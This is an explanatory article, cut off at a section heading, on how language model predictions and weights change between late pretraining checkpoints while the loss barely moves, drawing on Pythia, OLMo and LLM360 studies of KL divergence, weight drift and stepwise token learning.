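# How language models change between training checkpoints while the training loss barely moves

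## What checkpoints are and which models publish them

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Published research models have from 70 million to 32 billion weights. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model, which means repeatedly running text through it, comparing its predictions with what actually followed, and adjusting the weights a little. This takes weeks or months. The long first phase of training, on general text, is called pretraining. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training.

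Developers save checkpoints so that a hardware fault doesn't force them to start the run over. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long run at the company Gensyn that engineering problems split into seven segments, with each restart loading an earlier saved copy. Most developers publish only the final weights. A few publish the whole series, so outsiders can load two neighbouring checkpoints and work out what training changed between them.

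### Tokens, steps and loss

Models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In each training step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes which direction of change in each weight would have improved the predictions, and moves all the weights slightly that way. The learning rate sets how far they move. Developers normally raise it from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it for the rest of the run. In Pythia, the most studied family of published checkpoints, the learning rate rises for the first 1% of steps and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so a late step moves the weights less than an early one.

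The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The training loss is the average of these values, measured in nats. It never reaches zero on real text, because nobody can predict every next word. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) cites an upper estimate of 1.69 nats per token for this unpredictability, taken from earlier work by DeepMind.

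Loss compares a model with the text. To compare two models with each other, researchers use the KL divergence. If one model gives the possible next tokens probabilities $P(x)$ and the other gives them $Q(x)$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

averaged over many positions in a text. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions agree. Dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits, and dividing again by the average number of bytes in a token gives bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently.

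Two models can have the same loss and still have a large KL divergence between them. Suppose a text has two positions, with only two possible tokens at each. One model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at the first position and 0.1 at the second, and the other model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of 1.20 nats, yet the divergence between them is 1.76 nats at each position. A model's predictions can therefore change a lot while its loss stays flat, and measurements are needed to find out how much real models change late in training.

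All the models below are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For the current token, a head computes how much each earlier token matters and copies information from those tokens in that proportion. After "The keys to the cabinet", a head that copies from "keys" helps the model to prefer "are" over "is". The smallest Pythia model has 48 heads and the largest has 1,440. A circuit is the smallest set of heads and other components that researchers find sufficient to reproduce the model's behaviour on some task. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for parts of the network that correlate with a behaviour. The stricter definition matters here because a claim that a task has moved from one circuit to another is hard to test if correlation is enough to define a circuit.

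### The public suites

The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models for studying the training process (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). It trained eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and then trained all eight again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model saw the same text in the same order. Each of the 16 models has 154 public checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. One step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion.

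Two neighbouring late checkpoints are therefore 2,097,152,000 tokens apart, about 0.7% of the run. Between them, the model trains on a million sequences over a thousand updates. If an ability appeared at step 100,200 and vanished by step 100,900, the checkpoints at 100,000 and 101,000 would not show it. Nor is it possible to tell from them whether a change took ten steps or the full thousand, or to trace it to a particular batch.

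A determined researcher can retrain part of a run, because EleutherAI published the tools for rebuilding each batch. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns switched to the feminine, and measured gender bias fell on a targeted benchmark. Changing the text late in training can therefore change a model's behaviour, but this experiment did not test for drift under an unchanged recipe.

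Retraining a model will not normally reproduce its original checkpoints, though. Chips round the results of long sums, and the order of adding affects the last digits, so a rerun ends with slightly different weights. To avoid this, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation in training Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that any step replays exactly. They published a checkpoint every 100 steps.

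The second Pythia set was trained on text without near-duplicates, which runs out after about 207 billion tokens. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), the last 48,000 steps therefore go over the same documents again, so a late change in those models may come from seeing text a second time. The study left out the 2.8-billion-weight model because its checkpoints may not match its data order. Faulty checkpoints of this kind can be mistaken for sudden learning.

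The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are newer and were trained on far more text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage recipe. Pretraining uses mostly web text and takes at least 90% of the computation. Mid-training then switches to a mix with more mathematics and more carefully chosen documents, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. For the model with 7 billion weights (7B), Ai2 ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders and averaged the three sets of weights, so the final model does not come from any single training step. Comparing it with the last pretraining checkpoint therefore combines the effects of new data, a new learning rate schedule and averaging.

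Ashoff and Rodu count 267 published checkpoints for the 1B model across the two stages. The first stage alone covers about 4 trillion tokens, so even if all 267 came from it, they would be 15 billion tokens apart on average, seven times the gap between Pythia checkpoints. Ai2 also published a finer set of 37 checkpoints for the same model, at 1,000-step intervals. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this set, which ends at step 36,000 and covers only the first 2% of training.

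Olmo 3 adds a further stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 billion for the long-document stage in the 7B model and 100 billion in the 32B. In the 7B checkpoints used in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026), these stages end at steps 1,413,814, 47,600 and 11,921. That is about 4.2 million tokens per step in the first and last stages but only 2.1 million in mid-training, so tokens are a better measure than steps for comparing stages. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the public series also has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, which limits studies of early learning much more than studies of late training.

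Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) released two 7B models, with their data and training code, in *LLM360*. For Amber, an English model, they shuffled all 1.26 trillion training tokens, split them into 360 equal chunks and published 360 checkpoints. Because of the shuffle, each chunk should resemble the next, so a shift in the training data should not explain changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Crystal (CrystalCoder in the paper) was trained on English and code and has 143 checkpoints, separated by nearly three times as many tokens as Amber's.

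The table sets the spacings side by side. Where a source gives only totals, the gap is plain division.

| Model | Tokens in pretraining | Public checkpoints | Tokens between late neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 400 billion | every 100 steps, about 810 | 0.47 billion, then 0.94 billion in the last tenth | Donaghy and colleagues |
| Pythia, each size | 300 billion | 154 | 2.1 billion | Biderman and colleagues |
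| Amber | 1.26 trillion | 360 | 3.5 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| Crystal | 1.4 trillion | 143 | 9.8 billion | Liu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 267 over two stages | at least 15 billion on average | Ashoff and Rodu |
| SmolLM3 | not compared | every 40,000 steps | 94 billion | *Learning to Read Out* |

Some public series are coarse. Consecutive checkpoints of the model in the bottom row, from the company Hugging Face, are almost a third of a Pythia run apart. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that pretraining checkpoints remain rare compared with finished models. This is why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia and OLMo.

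### How little the loss falls

Donaghy and colleagues scored Open-1B's checkpoints on one fixed set of text kept out of training, so their losses can be compared directly. The loss started at 6.59 nats and fell to 2.63 after 200 billion tokens, halfway through training. It was 2.59 at 350 billion tokens and 2.58 at the end. The loss fell by 0.05 nats in the second half, which is less than 2% of its value at the halfway point and a little over 1% of the total fall. It fell by 0.01 in the last eighth, the smallest change visible at two decimal places. Over the second half, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to the correct next token rose from 7.2% to 7.6%.

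The training loss was even less informative. Averaged over 2,000 steps, it was 2.61 at the halfway point and 2.60 at the end, but in between it ranged from 2.56 to 2.66. Donaghy and colleagues attributed this variation, which was ten times the net change, to the varying mix of text in the batches.

One small model with an unusual numerical design is not enough to generalize from, and Gensyn also doubled the batch size for the last tenth of the run. Pythia's loss, by contrast, fell quickly early in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the loss of the 160-million-weight Pythia on a fixed sample of the Pile fell from 3.734 at step 1,000 to 2.677 at step 10,000, a drop of more than one nat in under 7% of the run.

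For the rest of a Pythia run, *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* offers a formula. It fits the loss of four Pythia sizes, and of OLMo 2 models, with

$$L=\frac{c}{\tau^{\alpha}}+L_0,\qquad \alpha\approx\tfrac13.$$

Here $\tau$ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, and $L_0$ is the part of the loss that more training cannot remove, because it comes from the size of the model and the unpredictability of language. Under Pythia's learning-rate schedule, the second half of the steps contributes only about 24% of the final $\tau$, and the last tenth about 2%. By the formula, the removable part of the loss therefore shrinks by about 9% over the second half and by less than 1% over the last tenth. These percentages are calculated from a fitted curve, and the fit uses two checkpoints from the second half of each run, so it could easily miss a bump between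 them. Still, it suggests that much of the flattening happens because developers lower the learning rate, so a flat loss curve does not show that the model had nothing left to learn.

### Three kinds of qualitative shift

When the loss is this flat, a qualitative shift is a change in what a model does or how it does it, rather than a small change in how well it does it. Researchers use the term for three fairly different things, which need different evidence.

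The most familiar change is a score crossing a threshold. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) date a skill to the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passes a fixed mark such as 80%. They tracked 91 simple tasks in nine models, including Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 models, and found that skills passed the mark in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This agreement did not hold when they set the mark as a fraction of each model's own best score, so the finding depends partly on how the mark is set. A model can also pass a fixed mark by going from 79% to 81% without doing anything new. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong exaggerates small improvements. A model with a 0.8 chance of getting each token right gets a five-token answer right about a third of the time, and at 0.95 it succeeds more than three-quarters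 of the time.

A model can also keep producing the same output with different internal parts. One set of attention heads may perform a task at step 90,000 and another at step 120,000, with no change in the score. Testing outputs can't reveal this, so researchers have to switch off components at each checkpoint to see which ones the task depends on.

The remaining kind of change is in how a model responds to unusual inputs, which barely affect the average loss because they hardly occur in the text on which developers measure it. Suppose some type of text makes up one token in 100,000, and the model's probability for the correct token there falls from 50% to 0.5%. A user who relied on that type of text would find the model broken, but the average loss would rise by less than 0.00005 nats, about 1/200 of the 0.01 improvement Open-1B made in the last eighth of its training.

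The question is whether the small changes late in training regularly cause shifts of these kinds, or whether the apparent shifts come from the choice of threshold, chance variation in a small test, a faulty file or a deliberate change in the recipe. It is hard to show that they happen regularly, because the second half of training in the 16 Pythia models alone gives more than 1,100 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and a search through that many pairs will find something striking even if such shifts are uncommon. Repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's starting weights and data order, helps separate the effects of the recipe from chance differences between runs.

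## How far weights and predictions move between late checkpoints

Researchers can compare neighbouring checkpoints without choosing a test task by computing the weight displacement, which is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, or the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Late in a Pythia run, the weights keep moving away from any given checkpoint, while the predictions shift a little over the first thousand steps after it and hardly any further over the next nine thousand. Most of the evidence comes from Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*.

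### Turning a model into 10,000 numbers

Calculating the exact KL divergence between two models would require their probabilities for every possible text, so Kishino and colleagues estimate it using a method from *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama and colleagues, 2025). Oyama and colleagues cut part of the Pile into chunks of at most 1,024 bytes and drew 10,000 of them at random. The chunks average 972 bytes and include prose, code, scientific papers and forum posts. A model's log-likelihood for a chunk is its total loss on that chunk with the sign reversed, and the 10,000 log-likelihoods together form the model's log-likelihood vector.

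The vectors then go through a step called double-centring. Write $\ell_i(x_s)$ for the log-likelihood of text $s$ under model $i$. From each value, subtract that model's average over all texts, and then subtract the average of the results over all the models in the comparison. Call what remains $q_{is}$. With $N=10{,}000$ texts,

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2 .$$

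The average over models cancels when one model's vector is subtracted from another's, so it only places all the models on a common map. Subtracting the average over texts, however, turns the right-hand side into the variance, across texts, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. If a later checkpoint improved on every text by the same amount, this estimate would be zero. It measures only uneven change, where the model gets better at some texts relative to others, which the average loss does not show.

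For a text that the first model wrote, let $d$ be the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second model's. The KL divergence is the mean of $d$. Because the second model's probabilities add up to 1, the average of $e^{-d}$ is 1. If $d$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that average is $e^{-\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, which equals 1 only when $\mu=\sigma^2/2$, so the KL divergence is half the variance. The formula uses real text instead of text written by the first model, so it also requires both models to be good approximations of the process that produced the real text. Two late checkpoints of one model should meet that condition better than two unrelated models do.

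### The scale

Kishino and colleagues applied this to five Pythia sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to more 410M models trained from different seeds. They left out two seeds whose training had loss spikes and one faulty checkpoint of the 1B model.

| Comparison | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) | Multiple of the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 | 1 |
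| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 | 6 |
| Same Pythia model, different seeds | 0.12 | 11 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 36 |
| Model before and after rounding its weights to 8 bits | 0.44 | 40 |
| Different Pythia sizes | 0.48 | 44 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 | 200 |

Neighbouring late checkpoints typically differ by 0.01 to 0.05, and models of different sizes by 0.15 to 1.7. The closest pair of sizes is 1B and 1.4B. The fine-tuning and rounding rows come from popular models of other families, so their multiples are only a rough guide. The fine-tuning results also vary widely, and their mean is 1.5, almost four times the median, because a few fine-tuned models moved very far from their base.

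A value of 0.011 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 nats in the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints on a 972-byte text. Kishino and colleagues estimate the unpredictability of these texts at about 0.71 bits per byte, or roughly 480 nats for the whole text. After subtracting the average change, a thousand late steps therefore typically move a model's loss on one short passage by less than 1%. This movement is too large to be sampling error. For the 410M model, the divergence between steps 100,000 and 101,000 was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.0004, and a fresh draw of 10,000 texts from the same corpus gave nearly identical results (a correlation of 0.99 across pairs of checkpoints).

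The most useful comparison is probably with a change of random seed, which makes a much larger difference than late training does. Two models trained by the same recipe from different seeds end up about eleven times further apart than two neighbouring late checkpoints.

### Weights wander and predictions stay close

How the distance grows with time is more informative than its size over one interval. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, took five image-recognition networks that had already finished training and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Performance had converged, yet the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps $k$:

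$$\lVert \theta_k-\theta_*\rVert^2\;\propto\;k^{c}.$$

The power $c$ is the diffusion exponent. It is 2 for motion in a straight line at constant speed, 1 for a random walk with independent steps, and 0 for jitter around a fixed point, where the distance from the start stops growing. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* studied image networks, as did much of the earlier work on weight diffusion. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reported an exponent above 1 early in training and 0.78 later.

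Kishino and colleagues fitted the same law separately to Pythia's weights and to its log-likelihood vectors, whose squared distance is proportional to the KL divergence. They measured the distance from step 120,000 to each later checkpoint up to step 130,000. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Pythia size | Exponent, weights | Exponent, predictions | Growth of squared weight distance over 10 times the steps | Growth of KL divergence over 10 times the steps |
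|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 1.1 | 0.15 | 12.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 1B | 0.83 | 0.20 | 6.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.21 | 8.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 2.8B | 0.90 | 0.26 | 7.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 6.9B | 0.92 | 0.33 | 8.3 times | 2.1 times |

In the 1.4B model, increasing the gap between checkpoints from 1,000 to 10,000 steps multiplies the squared weight distance by $10^{0.91}$, or about 8, but the KL divergence by only $10^{0.21}$, or about 1.6.

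A simple model of this is that predictions drift slowly and each checkpoint deviates at random from that drift. The KL divergence between two checkpoints would then have a constant part, due to the two deviations, and a part that grows in proportion to the steps between them. Since the divergence grows only 1.6 times when the gap grows tenfold, the constant part must make up about 93% of the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints. Under these assumptions, most of the difference between the checkpoints at steps 120,000 and 121,000 is fluctuation that later training replaces with different fluctuation, and only about 7% lasts. For the 6.9B model, 13% lasts. A skill that seems to vanish between two late neighbours may therefore return a few thousand steps later.

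These percentages are reliable only if the simple model is accurate, and Kishino and colleagues did not test it against their power law. The power law also fits predictions less closely than weights. Averaged over different starting steps, it explains over 99% of the variation in weight distance at every model size, but for predictions it explains 85% in the 410M model and 98% in the 6.9B model.

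The prediction exponent rises with model size, but this is weak evidence about much larger models because EleutherAI also trained its bigger models with lower learning rates. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) lists peak rates of 0.0003 for both the 410M and 1B models and 0.00012 for the 6.9B model. The exponent does rise from 0.15 to 0.20 between the 410M and 1B models, which had the same peak rate, but that is only one comparison.

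The weight exponents, on the other hand, can be explained by a random walk whose steps shrink in proportion to the learning rate. Pythia's schedule lowers the learning rate from about 16% to 12% of its peak between steps 120,000 and 130,000. Such a random walk would have an exponent of about 0.89 over this window, and four of the five models have exponents between 0.83 and 0.92.

The revised version of *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) treats as mainly an artefact of the plot a spiral that the earlier version reported models following during pretraining, with periods of 12,000 to 30,000 steps. The spiral appeared when t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep near neighbours together, compressed the 10,000 coordinates into three dimensions. Its period changed with the method's neighbourhood setting, so the spiral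 is not good evidence of a cyclical process in the training data.

### Why so much movement changes so little

Weights can change without changing predictions because many settings of the weights define the same function. The simplest example is permutation symmetry. Swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two hidden units in the same layer leaves the model's function unchanged but moves its weights far from their old values.

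Kishino and colleagues offer permutation as part of their explanation, but it isn't quite enough on its own, because a swap changes the weights in one jump and training changes them in small steps. For weights to drift slowly without changing predictions, there must be flat directions, meaning paths through the space of weights along which the loss stays the same. Transformers have some of these because an attention head multiplies the information it copies by one set of weights and then by another. Doubling the first set and halving the second leaves the result unchanged, as does every rescaling in between. Kishino and colleagues connect permutations to flat directions through a result in statistics, which shows that the redundancy permutations create also produces directions in which small weight changes don't affect predictions.

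There is some direct evidence that late checkpoints sit in one connected low-loss region. *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training* (2023) mixed the weights of pairs of Pythia-1B checkpoints, such as those from steps 2,000 and 20,000, in varying proportions and scored the mixtures on held-out books and emails. If two checkpoints were in separate low-loss regions, an equal mixture would do badly. Mixtures of the earliest checkpoints did, but pairs soon became connected in this sense and appeared to stay so until the end of training.

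Many of the neurons (hidden units) that respond most to a given pattern can change while the loss barely moves. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mostly on computer code, through two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. For each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, he found the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. Late in training, over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, about 30% of each set changed beyond what measurement noise explained. He could measure the loss in 24 series at points where the grammar largely decides the next token. Over the same period, it stayed flat in 20 of them and rose slightly in the other four.

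Wilam also compared how far the weights moved with how far they would have moved if each step were unrelated to the last. He assumed that OpenCoder's optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) moves each weight by about the learning rate at every step, so $D$ unrelated steps would carry it a distance of the learning rate times $\sqrt{D}$. In the one layer he examined, the weights covered 0.65 of that distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in the run and only 0.30 late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. The learning rate was constant, so it can't explain the drop, and Wilam says his data cannot identify the cause. The weights were more tightly confined than the Pythia exponents suggest, though this compares one layer of a code model with whole models trained on a different schedule.

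### Weight norms in Pythia and OLMo

Displacement reflects changes in both the size of the weights and their direction. The norm, the distance of the weights from zero, measures only the size. *Basic facts about language models during training*, a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, tracks norms at every thousandth step in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. In the feed-forward layers, the blocks between attention layers, norms rise quickly, peak between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then decline. The decline is smaller in larger models, and in the largest one the norms level off instead. Distance from the starting weights follows much the same pattern.

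This can be consistent with Kishino's random walk, although weights that keep moving away from each recent checkpoint might be expected to keep moving away from the start too. Weight decay, a standard rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, limits the weights' overall size, but a model with billions of weights can still change direction constantly. Its distance from one old point can then level off while the distance between recent checkpoints keeps growing.

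Ding fitted a curve to the spread of weight sizes in each matrix, which gave one number for the typical size and another for the shape of the spread. In the small Pythia models, the typical size in the matrices that write out each attention layer's results peaked near step 10,000 and then shrank as the learning rate fell. In the 6.9B model, the largest in this group, it was still rising at the end of training. The shape barely changed in those matrices, even though the weights moved far and changed direction. Two checkpoints can therefore have almost identical weight statistics even when their weights are far apart.

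*Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) found that, by contrast, the weight norm of the July 2024 version of OLMo 7B fell throughout pretraining, excluding the embeddings (the table that converts tokens into vectors). Meanwhile, the gap between a few very large weights and the rest widened. One of Merrill's two measures of these outliers fell early and began to rise only after step 40,000, so some of this widening happened later in training. He suspected that the outliers contributed to the model's training instability, but he did not test whether they changed its behaviour on any task.

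Wilam found the opposite trend in OpenCoder, where the three weight matrices he examined grew by 81% to 89%. Norms can rise, fall or peak midway in models that train successfully, so none of these patterns alone indicates a qualitative shift. Learning rate and weight decay explain part of the variation. Across five Pythia sizes, Ding found that final weight size roughly followed the square root of the ratio between learning rate and weight decay, with a correlation of 0.94. But OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 at 7B have the same published settings, and their final weights differ in size by a factor of five.

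Conjecture saw abrupt changes only in the matrices that determine what each attention head looks for. In some layers of some models, the distance of these matrices from their starting weights jumped at around step 20,000. The jump has no agreed explanation. It can't mark the end of the learning rate's warm-up, as Conjecture guessed, because Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430. Weights generally move by different amounts in different parts of a model. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, in its own pretraining runs at OLMo 2 sizes, the largest weight changes were in the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for each possible token.

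### What the learning rate does to all of this

Much of the slowdown in how predictions change late in a Pythia run follows from the learning rate schedule. For the 410M model, the KL divergence between predictions a thousand steps apart was 0.069 at step 10,000, 0.053 at step 50,000 and 0.023 at step 100,000. The learning rate at those steps was 99%, 76% and 29% of its peak. The ratio of KL divergence to the fraction of peak learning rate is nearly constant, at 0.070, 0.069 and 0.079. Three points are suggestive at best, but this is what one would expect if the predictions were jittering by an amount that shrank with the size of the updates.

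*Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) describes the model before annealing, the phase in which developers lower the learning rate, as bouncing between the steep walls of a long valley in the loss. The bounces mostly cancel, so the model makes slow progress along the valley floor. A lower learning rate damps the bouncing and lets the model settle. *Straight to Zero* (2025) similarly attributes the benefit of lowering the learning rate late in training mainly to reduced gradient noise, the random differences between updates computed from different batches.

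The closest thing to a direct test of the learning rate's effect comes from diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) compared weights 1,000 steps apart, between steps 400,000 and 405,000, under several learning rate schedules. The weights moved furthest with a constant learning rate and least with a decaying one. For language models, the *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the distance between checkpoints, per billion training tokens, shrank during training, but it doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from other causes.

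Lowering the learning rate also lowers the loss. For diffusion language models, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a consistent reduction of 2.45%. For ordinary language models, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that decaying the rate over the last 20% of tokens reduced the loss more for larger models, higher learning rates and smaller batches. The effects of learning rate and batch size fit the idea that lowering the rate removes noise, but the effect of model size needs another explanation. For comparison, Open-1B's loss fell by less than 2% over the second half of its training.

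The drop in loss during annealing and the KL divergence between late checkpoints both depend on the size of the steps. A drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something new, and a small KL divergence is weak evidence that it has stopped learning. In Wilam's data, the turnover of neurons slowed for all 169 pieces of grammar in a branch where the learning rate decays. The mix of training data changed at the same moment, so either change could have caused the slowdown.

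### What the KL measurements could have missed

Kishino and colleagues cleaned their data, explicitly assuming that the KL divergence between neighbouring checkpoints changes continuously. According to their revised appendix, they first raised the lowest 2% of log-likelihood values to a common floor. They then scored each text by its largest jump between neighbouring checkpoints after warm-up, across all five model sizes, and removed the 300 texts (3%) with the highest scores. Removing more made little difference because the curves had already stabilized.

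That is a sensible way to measure typical movement but a bad way to look for sudden changes, because one large jump in one model was enough to remove a text from the analysis of all five. The formula squares differences, so such texts have a large effect on the estimate. One text whose log-likelihood moved by 100 nats would add about 0.0007 bits per byte, and fifteen would more than double the late median of 0.011. Kishino and colleagues give one example of a removed text, a meaningless string of symbols repeated over and over. But predicting a repeated string depends on copying from earlier tokens, and a sudden change in how well a model copies could be a real change in the model. Their paper doesn't report when the jumps happened or whether they reversed.

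The texts are also a sample of the corpus that Pythia trained on. They cover 17 categories but include few of the odd inputs that might reveal a shift. The earlier example of a collapse on one token in 100,000 would barely affect this measurement either. The 10,000 chunks hold perhaps 2.4 million tokens, of which about 24 would be affected. If those tokens fell in separate chunks, the collapse would add around 0.00004 bits per byte, about 0.3% of the ordinary difference between neighbouring late checkpoints.

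All the exponents come from one family of models, trained with a single type of schedule, and from checkpoints at least 1,000 steps apart. In the earlier version, Kishino and colleagues warned that closer checkpoints might give different exponents. In the revised version, they are more confident that the coarse spacing doesn't affect the results at longer timescales. That is reasonable, but what happens between checkpoints remains an open question.

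## How a smooth average loss hides sudden learning

The average loss barely changes when a model learns or loses a rare skill. Suppose a skill affects one token in a thousand, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 nats to 1. The model's probability for the correct token there rises from 0.7% to 37%, but the average loss falls by only 0.004 nats.

This drop is far smaller than the ordinary noise in a training loss. Open-1B's smoothed training loss swung over a range 25 times as wide. Single batches also vary by chance. If the average loss per sequence has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over the 1,024 sequences in a Pythia batch has a standard deviation of about 0.016 nats. Averaging about 120 batches on each side of the drop would make it visible if the mix of text stayed constant, but Open-1B's mix changed.

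Scoring every checkpoint on the same held-out text removes this source of noise, but a drop of 0.004 nats is still easy to miss. Even the 0.01-nat drop over the last eighth of Open-1B's training could reflect learning two or three skills that each lower the loss by about 0.004, or 250 skills that each affect one token in 100,000. If a model loses one skill while it gains another, the average loss may not change at all.

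### How sharp drops add up to a smooth curve

If a model learns 1,000 equally common skills, each over 1% of the run, and their starting times are spread evenly, about ten are in progress at any moment and the total loss falls in nearly a straight line. If it learns more skills early than late, the loss falls steeply and then flattens, as real loss curves do.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory. They assume that a model either has a skill or doesn't, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the $k$-th skill matters for a fraction of the text proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Each new skill therefore removes less loss than the one before. After $n$ skills, adding up the loss from all the skills still missing gives

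$$L_n-L_\infty\;\propto\;n^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if the model had every skill. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it matters, then the number of skills learned after $S$ steps grows as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the removable loss shrinks as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha=0.4$, the value in their toy experiment, doubling the length of a run increases the number of skills by 64% but reduces the removable loss by only 18%. In this theory, a model learns almost 40% of its skills in the second half of training.

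The toy experiment had 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. In each, the network had to predict whether the number of ones among three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the overall loss fell smoothly. On real text, however, when Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes instead of dropping once, which suggests that predicting a typical token depends on several skills.

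The best evidence for this picture over training time comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a 1.5B model on 300 billion tokens, as many as in a Pythia run, and followed the loss on individual tokens of a fixed validation set. For each token $i$ they fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{post}}+\Delta_i\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\bigr],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

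where $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness and $\tau_i$ the time of its midpoint. The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured loss. Many tokens had early midpoints and progressively fewer had late ones. Rare tokens, code and tokens that need a long stretch of context tended to come later. Wang and colleagues did not lower the learning rate after warm-up, so the thinning out of late drops in this run can't be the result of a decaying schedule.

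The loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds, which is good evidence that the drops were not noise. The drops were not necessarily large. The median was 0.815 nats, which makes the correct token about 2.3 times as likely. A wide enough S-shaped curve can also fit a slow decline, so a good fit alone does not show that the change was abrupt. More persuasively, when Wang and colleagues gave every token the same drop shape and kept only the measured timings, they still reproduced how fast the total loss fell.

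They then changed the mix of difficulties directly by training a small model on arithmetic expressions of one to ten operations, with every length equally common. The model learned the short expressions first and the long ones last, and its average loss fell in a nearly straight line, as in the example of evenly spread skills.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives an example of how the timing of improvements can determine whether the loss drops visibly or declines smoothly. It compares ordinary training of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with training that suppressed attention between grammatically related words. In the ordinary run, BERT abruptly got better at using contexts of every length at about the same time. In the altered run, the improvements came one after another, starting with the longest contexts, and the loss declined far more gradually. However, checkpoints were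 sparser around the ordinary run's transition, which may have made separate improvements look simultaneous.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

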